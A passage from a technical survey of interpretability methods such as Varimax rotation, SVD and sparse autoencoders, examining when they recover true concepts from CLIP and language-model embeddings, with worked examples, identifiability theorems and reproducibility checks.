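Both components have variance 1 at every angle, so variance can't reveal the right one. The fourth power can. When we expand x⁴ and take the average, the terms with odd powers vanish because the concepts are independent and have mean 0, which leaves

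E[x⁴] = E[z₁⁴] cos⁴t + 6 cos²t sin²t + E[z₂⁴] sin⁴t

Let e₁ and e₂ be the concepts' excess kurtoses. Since 3 = 3(cos²t + sin²t)², subtracting 3 from both sides shows that x has an excess kurtosis of e₁ cos⁴t + e₂ sin⁴t. Similarly, w has e₁ sin⁴t + e₂ cos⁴t. Their total is

(e₁ + e₂)(cos⁴t + sin⁴t)

The Varimax score differs from this total only by a constant. The second factor is 1 at 0 degrees, 0.625 at 30 degrees and 0.5 at 45 degrees. If e₁ + e₂ is positive, the score is highest when each component contains one concept and lowest when both contain an even mixture. Mixing independent variables makes them more Gaussian, and Varimax reverses this by finding the components whose kurtosis is furthest above that of a Gaussian.

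*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, by Han and Zhang, gives the general formula for the expected sum of fourth powers, 3k + (κ − 3)Σa⁴, for k concepts with variance 1 and the same kurtosis κ. The a's are the weights of the true concepts in the components. Σa⁴ reaches its maximum of k only when every component contains a single concept.

### Attributes that are too common

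Many attributes are either present in a picture or absent. If such an attribute occurs in a share p of the inputs, its excess kurtosis is

(1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

| Share of inputs with the attribute | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 5.1 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 30% | −1.2 |
| 50% | −2 |

The excess is negative when p is between about 21% and 79% (exactly, 1/2 ± 1/√12). Rohe and Zeng derive the same range for a model of overlapping social groups. They call the condition awkward and note that other rotations from the ICA literature would remove it.

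Suppose half of the pictures are outdoors, half contain people, and the two attributes are independent. We can code each as 1 or −1.

| Picture | True loadings | Loadings after 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, with people | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Outdoors, no people | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Indoors, with people | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Indoors, no people | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

The average fourth power is 1 for each true concept and 2 for each rotated component, so Varimax returns the mixture. The mixture also looks cleaner than the true concepts because half of its loadings are exactly zero. The top pictures for the first component all show people outdoors, so someone might reasonably call it "street life" or "crowds" without noticing the error, which no amount of data could correct.

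Varimax can separate a common attribute from a rare one, since the score for a pair depends on e₁ + e₂. For an attribute in half of the pictures and another in 5% of them, the sum is 13. If the first attribute is in half of the pictures, the second has to be in fewer than about 15% for the sum to be positive. With more than two concepts, a single pair with a negative sum makes the true components suboptimal, because rotating just that pair raises the score. A collection of photographs probably has several attributes that divide it fairly evenly, such as indoor or outdoor, day or night, and close-up or distant.

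Zhao and colleagues' two-cluster example of rotation-sensitive data fails the kurtosis condition, because its excess kurtosis is −0.5. If the centres are a distance m either side of the average and the noise has variance 1 in every direction, varimax applied to UD has the same expected score, 2k + 4m², for every rotation of the k components. With 50 components and m = 1, the expected score is 104 whether one component separates the clusters or all 50 do so slightly. SVD puts the separating direction first because it has the highest variance, but the rotation that follows depends only on sampling noise and could spread the separation across many components.

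Measuring the kurtosis of each rotated component on held-out embeddings can reveal some of these failures. Both components in the mixture of "outdoors" and "people" have a kurtosis of 2, so a researcher could see that the theorem does not apply to them. Mixtures of many common attributes are harder to recognise because their kurtosis is close to 3.

### What rotation adds to SVD

If the concepts are independent, the data are centred and the directions are perpendicular, the covariance matrix of the embeddings is

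Y diag(σ₁², …, σₖ²) Yᵀ

where the columns of Y are the concept directions and the σ²'s are the concepts' variances. This is already the form that SVD looks for. If no two variances are equal, SVD returns exactly the columns of Y, up to sign, for concepts of any kurtosis. It would even identify Gaussian concepts. So under the assumptions of Zhao and colleagues' model, the rotation is necessary only when variances are equal.

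Their proof contains the same fact in another form. Because they rotate UD rather than U, the components keep their unequal variances, and the expected score has two parts. One depends on kurtosis, and the other is twice the sum of the components' squared variances. Rotating components of unequal variance towards each other evens out their variances and lowers the second part, so that part favours the SVD axes. The kurtosis part favours the true concepts if they are rare.

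SVD and Varimax can conflict when attributes are common. If "outdoors" and "people" have different variances, SVD identifies both. But their true loadings each take only two values, equal in size and opposite in sign, so their Varimax score is zero and every mixture of the two scores higher. Varimax would therefore rotate SVD's correct answer by 45 degrees, however different the variances are.

In real samples, SVD also mixes concepts with nearly equal variances, because even independent concepts have a small chance correlation that rotates the components. With 10,000 embeddings, variances of 1.1 and 1 typically lead to an error of about 6 degrees, whereas variances of 1.01 and 1 lead to about 32 degrees, close to an even mixture. Varimax can correct this if the concepts are rare. This is useful because with 50 components, some variances are likely to be close together.

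Rotation can also help when the concept directions are not perpendicular, which seems likely for related concepts such as "dog" and "wolf". Suppose two independent concepts each occur in 5% of pictures with equal strength, and their directions are 60 degrees apart. The first SVD component points halfway between them, 30 degrees from each. The procedure of Zhao and colleagues returns two components that are each 15 degrees from one of the concepts, with about a quarter as much weight on the other. More data would not reduce this error, because the components must be perpendicular and so can't match directions that are 60 degrees apart.

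Rohe and Zeng's original method handles this case. It rotates U, whose columns all have the same variance, and models the data as ZBYᵀ, where the extra matrix B can stretch and mix the directions. Varimax then recovers the loadings of both concepts exactly in the limit of infinite data. Zhao and colleagues give up this exact recovery to keep the dictionary perpendicular, which they consider easier to interpret. If the aim is to find the true concepts in CLIP, I expect the original method to be the better choice, though perpendicular components are more convenient for deleting a concept from an embedding.

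SVD on centred embeddings would have separated CLIP's concepts if they had perpendicular directions, independent loadings and clearly different variances. The raw SVD components mixed furniture with animals, and screws with knitwear, so CLIP's concepts must lack at least one of these properties, unless the mixing occurred because the embeddings were not centred.

### Concepts that occur together

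Few attributes of photographs are independent. Leashes appear with dogs, and snow appears with skis. How much dependence can Varimax tolerate?

Consider two rare attributes with equal strength and perpendicular directions. Let q be the share of pictures that contain both, and u the share that contain only the first, which is also the share that contain only the second. The expected sum of fourth powers after a rotation by t is

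2(q + u) + (2q − u) sin²(2t)

For rare attributes, this is nearly the whole Varimax score. Varimax separates the attributes if 2q is less than u, because the score is then highest at 0 degrees, and merges them if 2q is greater than u. 2q equals u when each attribute appears in one third of the pictures that contain the other.

Suppose dogs and leashes each appear in 5% of pictures, and 4% contain both. The sum is 0.10 for the true concepts and 0.17 for the even mixture, so Varimax returns one component for "dog on a leash" and another that contrasts dogs without leashes with leashes without dogs. If only 1% of pictures contained both, Varimax would keep the attributes apart. SVD would mix them evenly in either case, because their variances are equal and their loadings are correlated. In this example, Varimax can therefore separate the attributes without independence, but it mixes them when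 more than a third of dog pictures also contain leashes, and that much overlap is not unusual.

One way to check for dependence is to square the rotated loadings and measure the correlation between components. Independent loadings have uncorrelated squares. In the mixture of "outdoors" and "people", the correlation is −1, because each picture has a zero loading on exactly one of the two components. The weaker components of CLIP embeddings, found earlier to grow and shrink together, also violate independence. For ViT-L/14, this began only after about 95 components, so it may not affect a decomposition with 50.

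### From unlimited data to a real sample

Like kurtosis searches, Varimax can raise its score by aligning components with individual inputs. This is why Han and Zhang find that n must be at least on the order of k². A typical input has length √k in the space of the k components, so aligning an axis with it adds about k² to the sum of fourth powers. Aligning half of the axes with inputs adds an amount proportional to k³. The true rotation adds (κ − 3)nk, which is smaller if n is well below k².

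With 50 components, aiming 25 axes at typical inputs in this way adds about 35,000. At 10,000 embeddings, concepts with an excess kurtosis of 1 add far more, 500,000. At 1,000 embeddings they add 50,000, and concepts with an excess kurtosis below about 0.7 would add less than axes aimed at an arbitrary set of inputs. Searching for the best inputs instead of using typical ones would raise that threshold.

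Low kurtosis also increases the amount of data required. Han and Zhang prove that a sample is large enough if n exceeds a constant times the larger of

k log n / (κ − 3)² and k² log² n / (κ − 3)

Halving the excess kurtosis quadruples the first requirement and doubles the second. They do not know whether this much data is necessary. Their result also assumes that the researcher's loadings differ from the true loadings only by a rotation, so it does not account for noise in the embeddings.

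Rohe and Zeng allow for noise and prove that the estimated loadings of every input converge to the true ones as the number of inputs n and the number of dimensions d grow at the same rate. Their proof requires the noise to be independent across the entries of the matrix. This is plausible for word counts but not for a neural network, where each entry of the output depends on the same earlier layers.

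That theorem requires the embedding dimension d to grow, because each input's loadings are estimated from its own d numbers, and having more numbers averages out the noise. CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings always have 512 dimensions, so adding pictures can improve the estimated directions but cannot remove the noise from one picture's loadings.

The theorem also requires n times the average size of the matrix entries to grow faster than (log n)^11.1. If the average is 1, n overtakes (log n)^11.1 only at around 10¹⁸ inputs, so the theorem gives no usable error bound for a dataset of 10,000 or even a billion pictures. Exponents like this usually reflect the proof technique rather than what the method needs in practice.

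### Fixed vocabularies

Zhao and colleagues also prove a result about methods such as SpLiCE, which choose their dictionary in advance. Suppose the embeddings are exactly A = Z\*C\*ᵀ, where C\* contains the true concept directions and Z\* their loadings. Let δ be the smallest distance between C\* and anything that linear combinations of the vocabulary can produce. Any reconstruction from the vocabulary then has an error of at least

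σₖ(Z\*)δ

where σₖ(Z\*) is the smallest singular value of the true loadings, a measure of how strongly the weakest independent pattern in them appears. The error here is the square root of the summed squared errors.

For instance, if a single concept has a root-mean-square loading of 1 over 10,000 pictures, σₖ is 100. If the vocabulary misses the concept's direction by 0.1, the error is at least 10. The squared error is then at least 100, which is 1% of the data's sum of squares, 10,000.

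The bound is of little use for SpLiCE. Its vocabulary has 15,000 entries in a 512-dimensional space, and if any 512 of them are linearly independent, they span the space, so δ and the bound are both zero. The theorem allows any number of words with positive or negative weights, whereas SpLiCE typically uses 5 to 20 words with non-negative weights. SpLiCE's poor reconstruction must come from these restrictions.

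Experiments by Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the number of words matters more than whether their weights can be negative. Allowing negative weights improved the cosine similarity only marginally. With 512 words per picture, SpLiCE matched the original embeddings' classification accuracy on ImageNet (55.2%) and slightly exceeded it on CIFAR100 (76.8% against 75.0%).

The choice of vocabulary still matters when only a few words are allowed. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words do not describe well. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. A useful bound would measure how well the best 20 words can reproduce an embedding, rather than how well all 15,000 can.

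Zhao and colleagues report much higher cosine similarity than SpLiCE for a comparable number of concepts. The improvement comes from SVD, since rotation doesn't change the reconstruction. The comparison also favours their method because, with k = 50, it gives every picture 50 loadings, many of them small but few exactly zero, while SpLiCE describes each picture with a short list of words. Some of the similarity in both methods comes from the average image embedding, which by itself has a cosine of about 0.69 with a typical image embedding.

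### Results on photographs

The main comparison with raw SVD shows two components from the ImageNet validation set. Zhao and colleagues selected one by hand, and its top pictures and captions are about butterflies feeding on flowers. They drew the other at random from the 50 and describe its theme as screws, but its top captions mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. These all involve long, thin objects, so the component may track a shape. The matching SVD component has the same top caption, "Picture with two drumsticks".

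An appendix shows 24 leading components that mostly look coherent, but it doesn't show SVD components for comparison. Nobody rated either set blind, and the pictures that score highest along a random direction can also share a theme. These examples make it plausible that rotation helps, but they don't measure how often it does.

In the quantitative experiments, Zhao and colleagues removed unwanted attributes from CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings. They split the embeddings into 50 components, used captions to identify those that varied with the unwanted attribute, and set their loadings to zero. CLIP then classified each picture by comparing the rebuilt embedding with short prompts such as "a waterbird". The experiments used three datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish two types of bird, and the unwanted attribute is the background. In iWildCam, the task is to sort camera-trap photographs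 into 182 classes, and the unwanted attribute is the location. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, and the unwanted attribute is eyeglasses.

| Measure | Original embeddings | Rebuilt from all 50 components | Unwanted components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
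| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.23% | 3.83% | 18.8% |
| iWildCam, average recall per class | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| CelebA, gap between average and worst group | 7.0 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

On Waterbirds, reducing the embeddings to 50 components barely changed the accuracy of the worst group (middle column), so the improvement came from removing the background components, not from the reduction itself. Two further controls would have been useful: removing the same number of components at random, and removing background components from the raw SVD.

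This success does not require identifying individual concepts, because deleting several components removes the whole space they span, and any rotation among those components would give the same result. If "forest" and "ocean" were mixed evenly over two components, removing both would work just as well. The experiment therefore tests only whether the method can divide the 50 dimensions into background and bird, a much weaker result than the theorem guarantees.

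The division is still notable because Waterbirds violates the independence condition by design. Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 images, which is the size of the training split, where most land birds appear against land backgrounds. In that split, SpLiCE's average weight on "bamboo" was 0.0196 for land birds and 0.0007 for water birds. The decomposition may have worked despite the violation because it found narrower attributes, such as a particular species or kind of forest, which overlap less than the two broad categories do.

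SpLiCE achieved something similar without a recovery theorem. Bhalla and colleagues trained a classifier on SpLiCE's loadings, then removed "bamboo", "forest" and related words from it, which raised accuracy for water birds on land from 48% to 60%. The classifiers differ, so these figures don't show which method is better. But because SpLiCE also improved accuracy, a good result on this task is weak evidence that the guarantee holds.

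The backgrounds are real attributes, so the experiment tests the removal of a spurious correlation, but the guarantee is supposed to prevent spurious concepts. Testing for spurious concepts would require decomposing data with known concepts and counting how many of the 50 components match none of them.

The iWildCam result is weaker than the tripled accuracy suggests. Average recall per class, which gives every class equal weight, reached only 0.006, while a classifier that gave every picture the same label would score 1/182, or 0.0055. Removing the location components may just have led CLIP to choose a more common class more often.

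On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose 0.9 percentage points over the original embeddings. Rebuilding the embeddings from 50 components accounted for 0.7 points, and removing the eyeglasses components added only 0.2. The removal raised average accuracy by more, from 78.1% to 82.6%, so the gap between average and worst-group accuracy more than doubled compared with the rebuilt embeddings and ended up wider than in the original ones.

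## When sparse dictionaries recover the true concepts

SVD and its rotations, such as Varimax, can't return more components than the embedding has dimensions. The conditions under which Varimax finds the true concepts therefore don't apply to a network that represents 10,000 concepts in 768 dimensions. Squires and Ravikumar note that ICA usually has the same limit.

The limit comes from linear algebra. Suppose a third concept, "surfboard", has direction y₃ = 0.6y₁ + 0.8y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the dog and beach directions from earlier. Raising the surfboard loading by 1 while lowering the dog loading by 0.6 and the beach loading by 0.8 leaves the embedding unchanged. Infinitely many sets of loadings therefore produce the same embedding, and no linear transformation can always recover the right one. Theorems for larger dictionaries assume sparsity instead of independence. If only a few concepts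 are active in any input, far fewer sets of loadings are possible.

### When a sparse code is unique

An embedding's code is its list of loadings on the dictionary. The number of loadings that can be active before the code becomes ambiguous depends on the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. In the example, any two of the three vectors are independent, but y₃ is a combination of the other two, so the spark is 3.

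A code is unique if it has fewer than spark/2 active entries. Suppose two different codes, each with at most s active entries, give the same embedding. Their difference has at most 2s active entries and gives the zero vector, so 2s or fewer dictionary vectors are linearly dependent. This is impossible if the spark is greater than 2s.

In the example, spark/2 is 1.5, so only codes with one active entry are certain to be unique. A picture of a surfboard with loading 5 has the embedding 5y₃, which is not a multiple of y₁ or y₂. Codes with two active entries are not unique. The embedding 2y₁ + y₂ also equals 1.25y₁ + 1.25y₃, so the same embedding can represent a dog on a beach or a dog with a surfboard. Both codes are exact and have only positive loadings.

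In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) build a dictionary like this in higher dimensions. They prove that two SAEs could share it and reconstruct every embedding equally well while activating different latents. The proof doesn't show that trained SAEs learn such dictionaries.

With probability 1, random directions in d dimensions have no exact coincidences of this kind. Any d of them are linearly independent, and d + 1 vectors are always dependent, so the spark is d + 1. Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic features in 100 dimensions, which have a spark of 101, so codes with up to 50 active entries are unique given that dictionary. The codes in their data had only about 20 active entries.

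Verifying the spark of a learned dictionary is much harder, because no known efficient algorithm computes it in general. An easily computed lower bound is 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two dictionary vectors. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, μ is about 0.49, so the bound is about 3.04. This guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active entry, although codes with up to 50 are in fact unique. For 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the bound would guarantee uniqueness for up to 4 active entries, whereas the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues used 160.

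A high spark also does not protect against noise. If the surfboard direction were 1 degree from the dog direction, the spark would still be 3, but a sideways error of less than 1% of the embedding's length could make "surfboard" fit a picture of a dog better than "dog" does.

### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

A researcher also has to learn the dictionary from the embeddings. Suppose every picture contains two concepts in varying amounts. Embeddings of dogs on beaches then lie in the plane spanned by "dog" and "beach", and embeddings of dogs in snow lie in the plane spanned by "dog" and "snow". The two planes meet in a single line, which is the dog direction.

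If dogs appear only on beaches, the dog pictures all lie in the plane spanned by the "dog" and "beach" directions. Any two distinct directions in that plane can rebuild those pictures with two active entries, so sparsity doesn't determine which direction is "dog". Concepts don't have to be independent, as the Varimax theorem requires, but each must appear with a variety of other concepts. Even if 80% of dog pictures contain a leash, the remaining 20% can be used to separate "dog" from "leash".

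Squires and Ravikumar derive the uniqueness of the dictionary from a more general theorem. If two models generate the same distribution of embeddings, then under the theorem's conditions some function converts one model's concepts into the other's. This function must turn allowed codes into allowed codes, and both models must combine concepts into embeddings in an allowed way. The concepts are identifiable if the only functions that meet both requirements make harmless changes, such as reordering and rescaling.

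For a linear dictionary whose codes have at most s active entries, Squires and Ravikumar show that a spark greater than 2s is enough to recover the true concepts. For example, if two mixtures of "dog" and "beach" replaced the original concepts, the code for a picture of a dog in snow would need three active entries instead of two. A limit of two active entries therefore rules out the mixtures.

The result assumes unlimited data and a positive probability for every combination of up to s concepts. With 3,200 features and 20 active, there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ combinations, so no real dataset could contain them all. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the spark of a trained SAE's decoder. If the decoder passes, the SAE is identifiable among models that meet the same conditions. They leave open whether the real embeddings come from any such model.

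### Fewer combinations, and some noise

Recovery does not require samples of every combination of concepts. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, require only that, for each concept, no other concept appears in every group that contains it, a condition they call the singleton intersection property.

For example, nine concepts can be arranged in a 3 × 3 grid, with each input containing the three concepts of one row or one column. Each concept is the only one shared by its row and column, so these six groups, out of 84 possible groups of three, are enough to recover the concepts. With 400 concepts and 20 active per input, 40 groups are enough out of roughly 3 × 10³³. In both cases, the amounts of the concepts must vary across inputs that contain the same group, and the concepts in any two groups together must be linearly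 independent.

Under these conditions, if a learned dictionary reconstructs every noiseless embedding to within a small enough ε, each true direction is within C₁ε of a learned one, after reordering and rescaling. The constant C₁ is large when the subspaces of different groups meet at small angles or the amounts vary little. Garfinkle and Hillar give a formula for C₁, but computing it is infeasible in general.

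The number of embeddings required is large. In the grid example, a competing dictionary of nine vectors could explain each embedding with any of its 84 triples. Among 169 embeddings from one group, at least three must use the same triple, because two per triple would account for only 168. Three independent embeddings then determine the subspace. Six groups require 1,014 embeddings in total.

For 3,200 concepts with 20 active, the general formula gives about 3 × 10⁵⁶ embeddings as enough in the worst case. Garfinkle and Hillar found in small simulations that a small fraction of the number given by the formula was nearly always enough. They don't prove how many embeddings are necessary.

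Nobody knows the true number of concepts in a network, so the theorem's treatment of dictionary size matters for SAEs. A dictionary with fewer vectors than there are concepts can't reach the required error. A larger one can, but it may miss some true concepts. In the 400-concept grid, a dictionary of 410 vectors is guaranteed to contain at least 390 of the concepts, but at 800 vectors the theorem no longer guarantees that any are included.

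The guarantee disappears sooner when groups overlap heavily. Suppose the 400 concepts form a ring and each input contains 20 neighbouring concepts. The guarantee then covers only 210 concepts for a dictionary of 410 vectors, and none for a dictionary of 422. An SAE sized to fit the available computing power could easily fall outside these limits.

### Whether two training runs agree

Nelson and colleagues adapt this theory to SAEs but define identifiability differently from Squires and Ravikumar. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. This definition doesn't involve the true concepts, so researchers can test whether an SAE meets it on real embeddings.

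They describe four conditions for agreement:

- The reconstruction error is low.
- The data cover the surface on which the embeddings lie densely enough.
- Concepts that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions.
- Concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

The third condition replaces the spark with a numerical measure. For a dictionary D and a number δ below 1, every code z whose active entries come from two observed inputs must satisfy

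(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

δ can be 0 if the directions are perpendicular, but it must be almost 1 if two of them are 1 degree apart. Checking only combinations that occur in the data makes the condition far easier to test than the spark.

For a sample of inputs, a researcher can compute the smallest δ from the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the active directions. The condition holds only if all eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. Nelson and colleagues report the eigenvalues' average squared distance from 1, which was 0.183 for a standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. This average can't confirm the condition, because with 80 active directions, one eigenvalue could be as high as 4.8 and the average could still be 0.183.

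The variety condition has two parts. First, for each latent, some pair of inputs must share that latent and no other. A researcher can look for such pairs directly, although a very rare latent may offer few. Second, the codes that share a given set of k active latents must fill a region with positive volume in k dimensions. Nelson and colleagues added this requirement after the paper's acceptance, when they translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that the original version was too weak.

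They consider violations of the volume requirement pathological, but the requirement may fail if k is larger than the number of ways the embeddings vary locally. This seems possible because the researcher chooses k. The requirement is also nearly impossible to check, because few inputs are likely to share exactly the same set of latents when there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 from 4,096.

Nelson and colleagues scale the embeddings to length 1. Their proof requires the reconstruction error on every input to be at most about 1/(24√k), or 0.0066 for k = 40, even with δ = 0 and the most favourable codes possible. The SAEs they trained on Pythia had average squared errors of 0.148 to 0.179, which correspond to an error of about 0.4. That is roughly 60 times the limit, so the theorem doesn't cover these SAEs.

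### Stability in practice

Nelson and colleagues trained four types of SAE with several seeds each, using 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per input. AbsTopK keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so a latent can also be negative. iSAE adds a penalty that pushes apart the directions of latents that are active together. iSAE-ME also replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines the latent activations over five passes.

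Two runs were compared by pairing their latents one to one using cosine similarity. Each cell in the table lists the squared error, the average absolute cosine between paired directions, and the overlap in active latents, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447, 0.61, 0.11 | 0.166, 0.81, 0.40 | 0.217, 0.84, 0.52 |
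| AbsTopK | 0.318, 0.94, 0.49 | 0.177, 0.87, 0.63 | 0.235, 0.86, 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.318, 0.93, 0.49 | 0.179, 0.86, 0.53 | 0.237, 0.85, 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.148, 0.80, 0.38 | 0.191, 0.81, 0.36 |

On the synthetic data, iSAE-ME gave almost identical results in every run. Its typical error of about 0.03 is five times the theoretical limit, so the limit is probably much stricter than necessary. On real embeddings, the same SAE had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable latents. For Pythia, its overlap of 0.38 means that two runs shared about 22 of the 40 active latents. AbsTopK runs shared about 31 of 40, with a higher error.

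Similar dictionaries don't guarantee similar codes. On DINOv2, TopK and AbsTopK had average dictionary cosines of 0.84 and 0.86, but their runs shared only about two thirds of the active latents for each input. Someone who uses an SAE to flag dangerous requests needs reproducible codes, so reporting only the cosine could be misleading.

More stable latents weren't clearly more useful either. On Pythia, all four types scored between 0.906 and 0.909 at detecting labelled concepts. Standard TopK was best at removing spurious correlations, although Nelson and colleagues suspect this test favours latents for which zero means "absent".

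### Concepts as probabilities

The dictionary theorems assume that embeddings are sparse combinations of concept directions. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead try to derive what a language model's embeddings contain from how the model learns to predict the next token. They treat each concept as a variable with a fixed set of values, such as past or present tense, and assume that these variables generate both the text so far and the next token.

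They prove that the vector a model uses for its prediction is then approximately

f(x) ≈ Au + b

where u lists the logarithm of the probability of each value of each concept, given the text x. If the text makes past tense 99.9% likely, the two entries for tense are about −0.001 and −6.9.

The proof requires three conditions. First, the model's output vectors for different tokens must differ in every dimension of the embedding space, which a researcher can check by computing the rank of the output matrix. Second, the text must determine the value of every concept almost completely. Third, the distribution of concepts must be nearly the same whichever token comes next. Researchers would need to know the true concepts to test the second and third conditions. Ambiguous text, such as a sentence that stops after "She walked to the bank", seems to violate the second condition.

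Even if all three conditions hold, the theorem doesn't provide a way to recover u, because many choices of A and u give the same f(x). Liu and colleagues add a sparsity assumption and cite dictionary learning theory. But they assume that the probabilities are sparse, whereas the uniqueness theorems above require sparsity in u, which contains the logarithms of those probabilities. If a concept has ten possible values and one is nearly certain, one logarithm is near zero and the other nine are large and negative. So u isn't sparse, and the uniqueness theorems don't directly apply.

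The experimental evidence is moderate. Liu and colleagues used 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one concept, to train classifiers that estimate the log-probabilities. The features their method extracted without labels had an average correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with these estimates, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. In tests on 113 classification datasets with few training examples, their method often scored higher than SAEs, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The better agreement with labelled concepts is encouraging but doesn't show that the other features are correct.

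### Why a dictionary misses the concepts

When a dictionary misses the true concepts because they aren't identifiable, better training can't help. For example, if dogs and leashes always appear together, a researcher needs pictures of dogs without leashes or an additional assumption about the concepts to tell them apart.

Training can also fail to find concepts that are identifiable from the data. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with equally frequent synthetic features, TopK found nearly all of the features, so the data contained enough information. The other three SAE types missed almost all of them and explained much less of the variance than the true dictionary would have.

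Nelson and colleagues traced part of such a failure on synthetic data to the encoder. AbsTopK learned similar dictionaries in every run, but the overlap in active latents was only 0.49. Keeping these dictionaries but replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that selects active directions one at a time, raised the overlap to 0.91. The same replacement lowered the overlap on Pythia and DINOv2, so the encoder is not the main problem there. They suspect that training gets stuck in poor solutions, but think it is also possible that the SAEs are too small.

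The model can also be wrong for the data. Standard TopK did badly on the synthetic data of Nelson and colleagues partly because the true loadings could be negative, which its latents can't represent. It would have needed two latents for each of the 4,096 concepts, one for each sign, but had only 4,096 in total. A researcher who knows about this mismatch can fix it by allowing negative activations.

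Curved concepts are harder to match. Suppose a network represents the time of year as a position on a circle, so late December is next to early January. No single direction corresponds to this concept. An SAE with 12 latents, one active at a time, would do best by spacing their directions evenly around the circle. It would explain about 98% of the variance, and people would probably interpret the latents as months.

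But the network has no separate concept for each month. Rotating all 12 directions by 15 degrees gives an equally good dictionary, whose latents run from the middle of one month to the middle of the next. With 24 latents, the reconstruction would improve and each latent would cover half a month, but neither 12 nor 24 is the true number of concepts. Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs in general as covering curved surfaces with flat patches. Their theorem is about whether two runs produce the same patches, which can happen even if the underlying concept is the whole surface.

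On real embeddings, comparing the errors of different runs can help distinguish these failures. If one run has a much lower error than the others, the others probably haven't found the best dictionary. If all runs have similar errors but different dictionaries, the concepts may not be identifiable at that level of error, or training may have many equally good local optima. A low error in every run doesn't rule out a curved concept.

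### How to run the reproducibility check

Rerunning the training tests whether a latent survives changes that should not affect a real concept. A useful version has four steps:

1. Train several SAEs on the same data with different seeds, then several more on separate portions of the data. Keep all other settings fixed.
2. Pair the latents of two runs one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible.
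3. Report the share of pairs above a stated cosine, preferably for more than one threshold.
4. On new inputs, measure how many of the active latents are the same in both runs.

The two runs need separate portions of the data because a component devoted to one unusual input can reappear under every seed if that input is in the training set. Near-duplicates, such as frames from the same video, should all go into the same portion. Latents should also be paired one to one. Otherwise, several latents in one run could match a single latent in the other and inflate the fraction counted as shared.

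Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B matched between training runs that differed only in their seed. Chance can't explain matches with a high cosine, since the closest of 131,000 random directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07 with a given latent. The failure of the other 70% to match doesn't show that they are spurious.

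Two runs might share 30% of their latents because every run finds the same core of real concepts and fills the rest of its dictionary with arbitrary directions. Alternatively, the network might have about 437,000 real concepts, of which each run finds 131,000 at random. A third run can distinguish these explanations, because all three runs would share 30% of their latents under the first and only 9% under the second. Probably neither is exactly right, since common concepts should be easier to find than rare ones, so it helps to report the shared fraction separately for frequent and rare latents.

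Dictionaries can also agree without recovering the true concepts. SVD has no random seed, so it returns the same components every time, but on the five pictures from the first section those components were "dog plus beach" and "dog minus beach". The circular concept would also pass a test of agreement. If two dictionaries each represent it with 12 evenly spaced latents, the latents can be paired so that each pair is at most 15 degrees apart. Every pair would then have a cosine of at least 0.96, even though the 12 concepts don't exist.

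### Archetypal SAEs

Some methods build stability into the dictionary. Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025, which require every dictionary vector to lie in the convex hull of the data. Each vector must therefore be a weighted average of real embeddings, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Nelson and colleagues report that this constraint improved the cosine similarity between runs.

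Each of the five pictures contains a non-negative amount of "dog" and "beach", so every weighted average of them does too. An unconstrained dictionary vector could point in any direction in that plane, but an archetypal one has to lie in the 90-degree range between "dog" and "beach". This rules out "dog minus beach" and narrows the range of directions that different runs can produce.

Part of the improvement may be automatic, because every weighted average of CLIP image embeddings includes their large common offset from the origin. Levi and Gilboa's measurements for ViT-B/32 imply that the averages of two unrelated groups of ten pictures would have a cosine similarity of about 0.90. If a researcher doesn't centre the embeddings first, two archetypal dictionaries could therefore look highly reproducible even if both consisted of arbitrary averages. Pairing random weighted averages in the same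 way would show how much agreement the constraint alone produces.

The constraint can also exclude the true direction. Suppose "dog" and "grass" have perpendicular directions, and every picture with a dog contains at least one unit of grass for every three units of dog. No average of these pictures can contain a smaller proportion of grass. The nearest allowed direction is 18 degrees from "dog", so training with any seed, on any portion of the data, would produce a direction at least that far away. A dictionary without the constraint could in principle find the true direction if the amount of grass varied enough and dogs also appeared with other things.

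## Testing single concepts while limiting false discoveries

A latent that reappears in every training run may still be unrelated to the attribute a researcher cares about, and the rotation test assesses the embeddings only as a whole. To find which latents are related to an attribute such as the sentiment of film reviews, a researcher can test each one against the labels. But if an SAE has 32,768 latents and none is related to the label, testing them all at the 5% level gives about 1,638 false positives.

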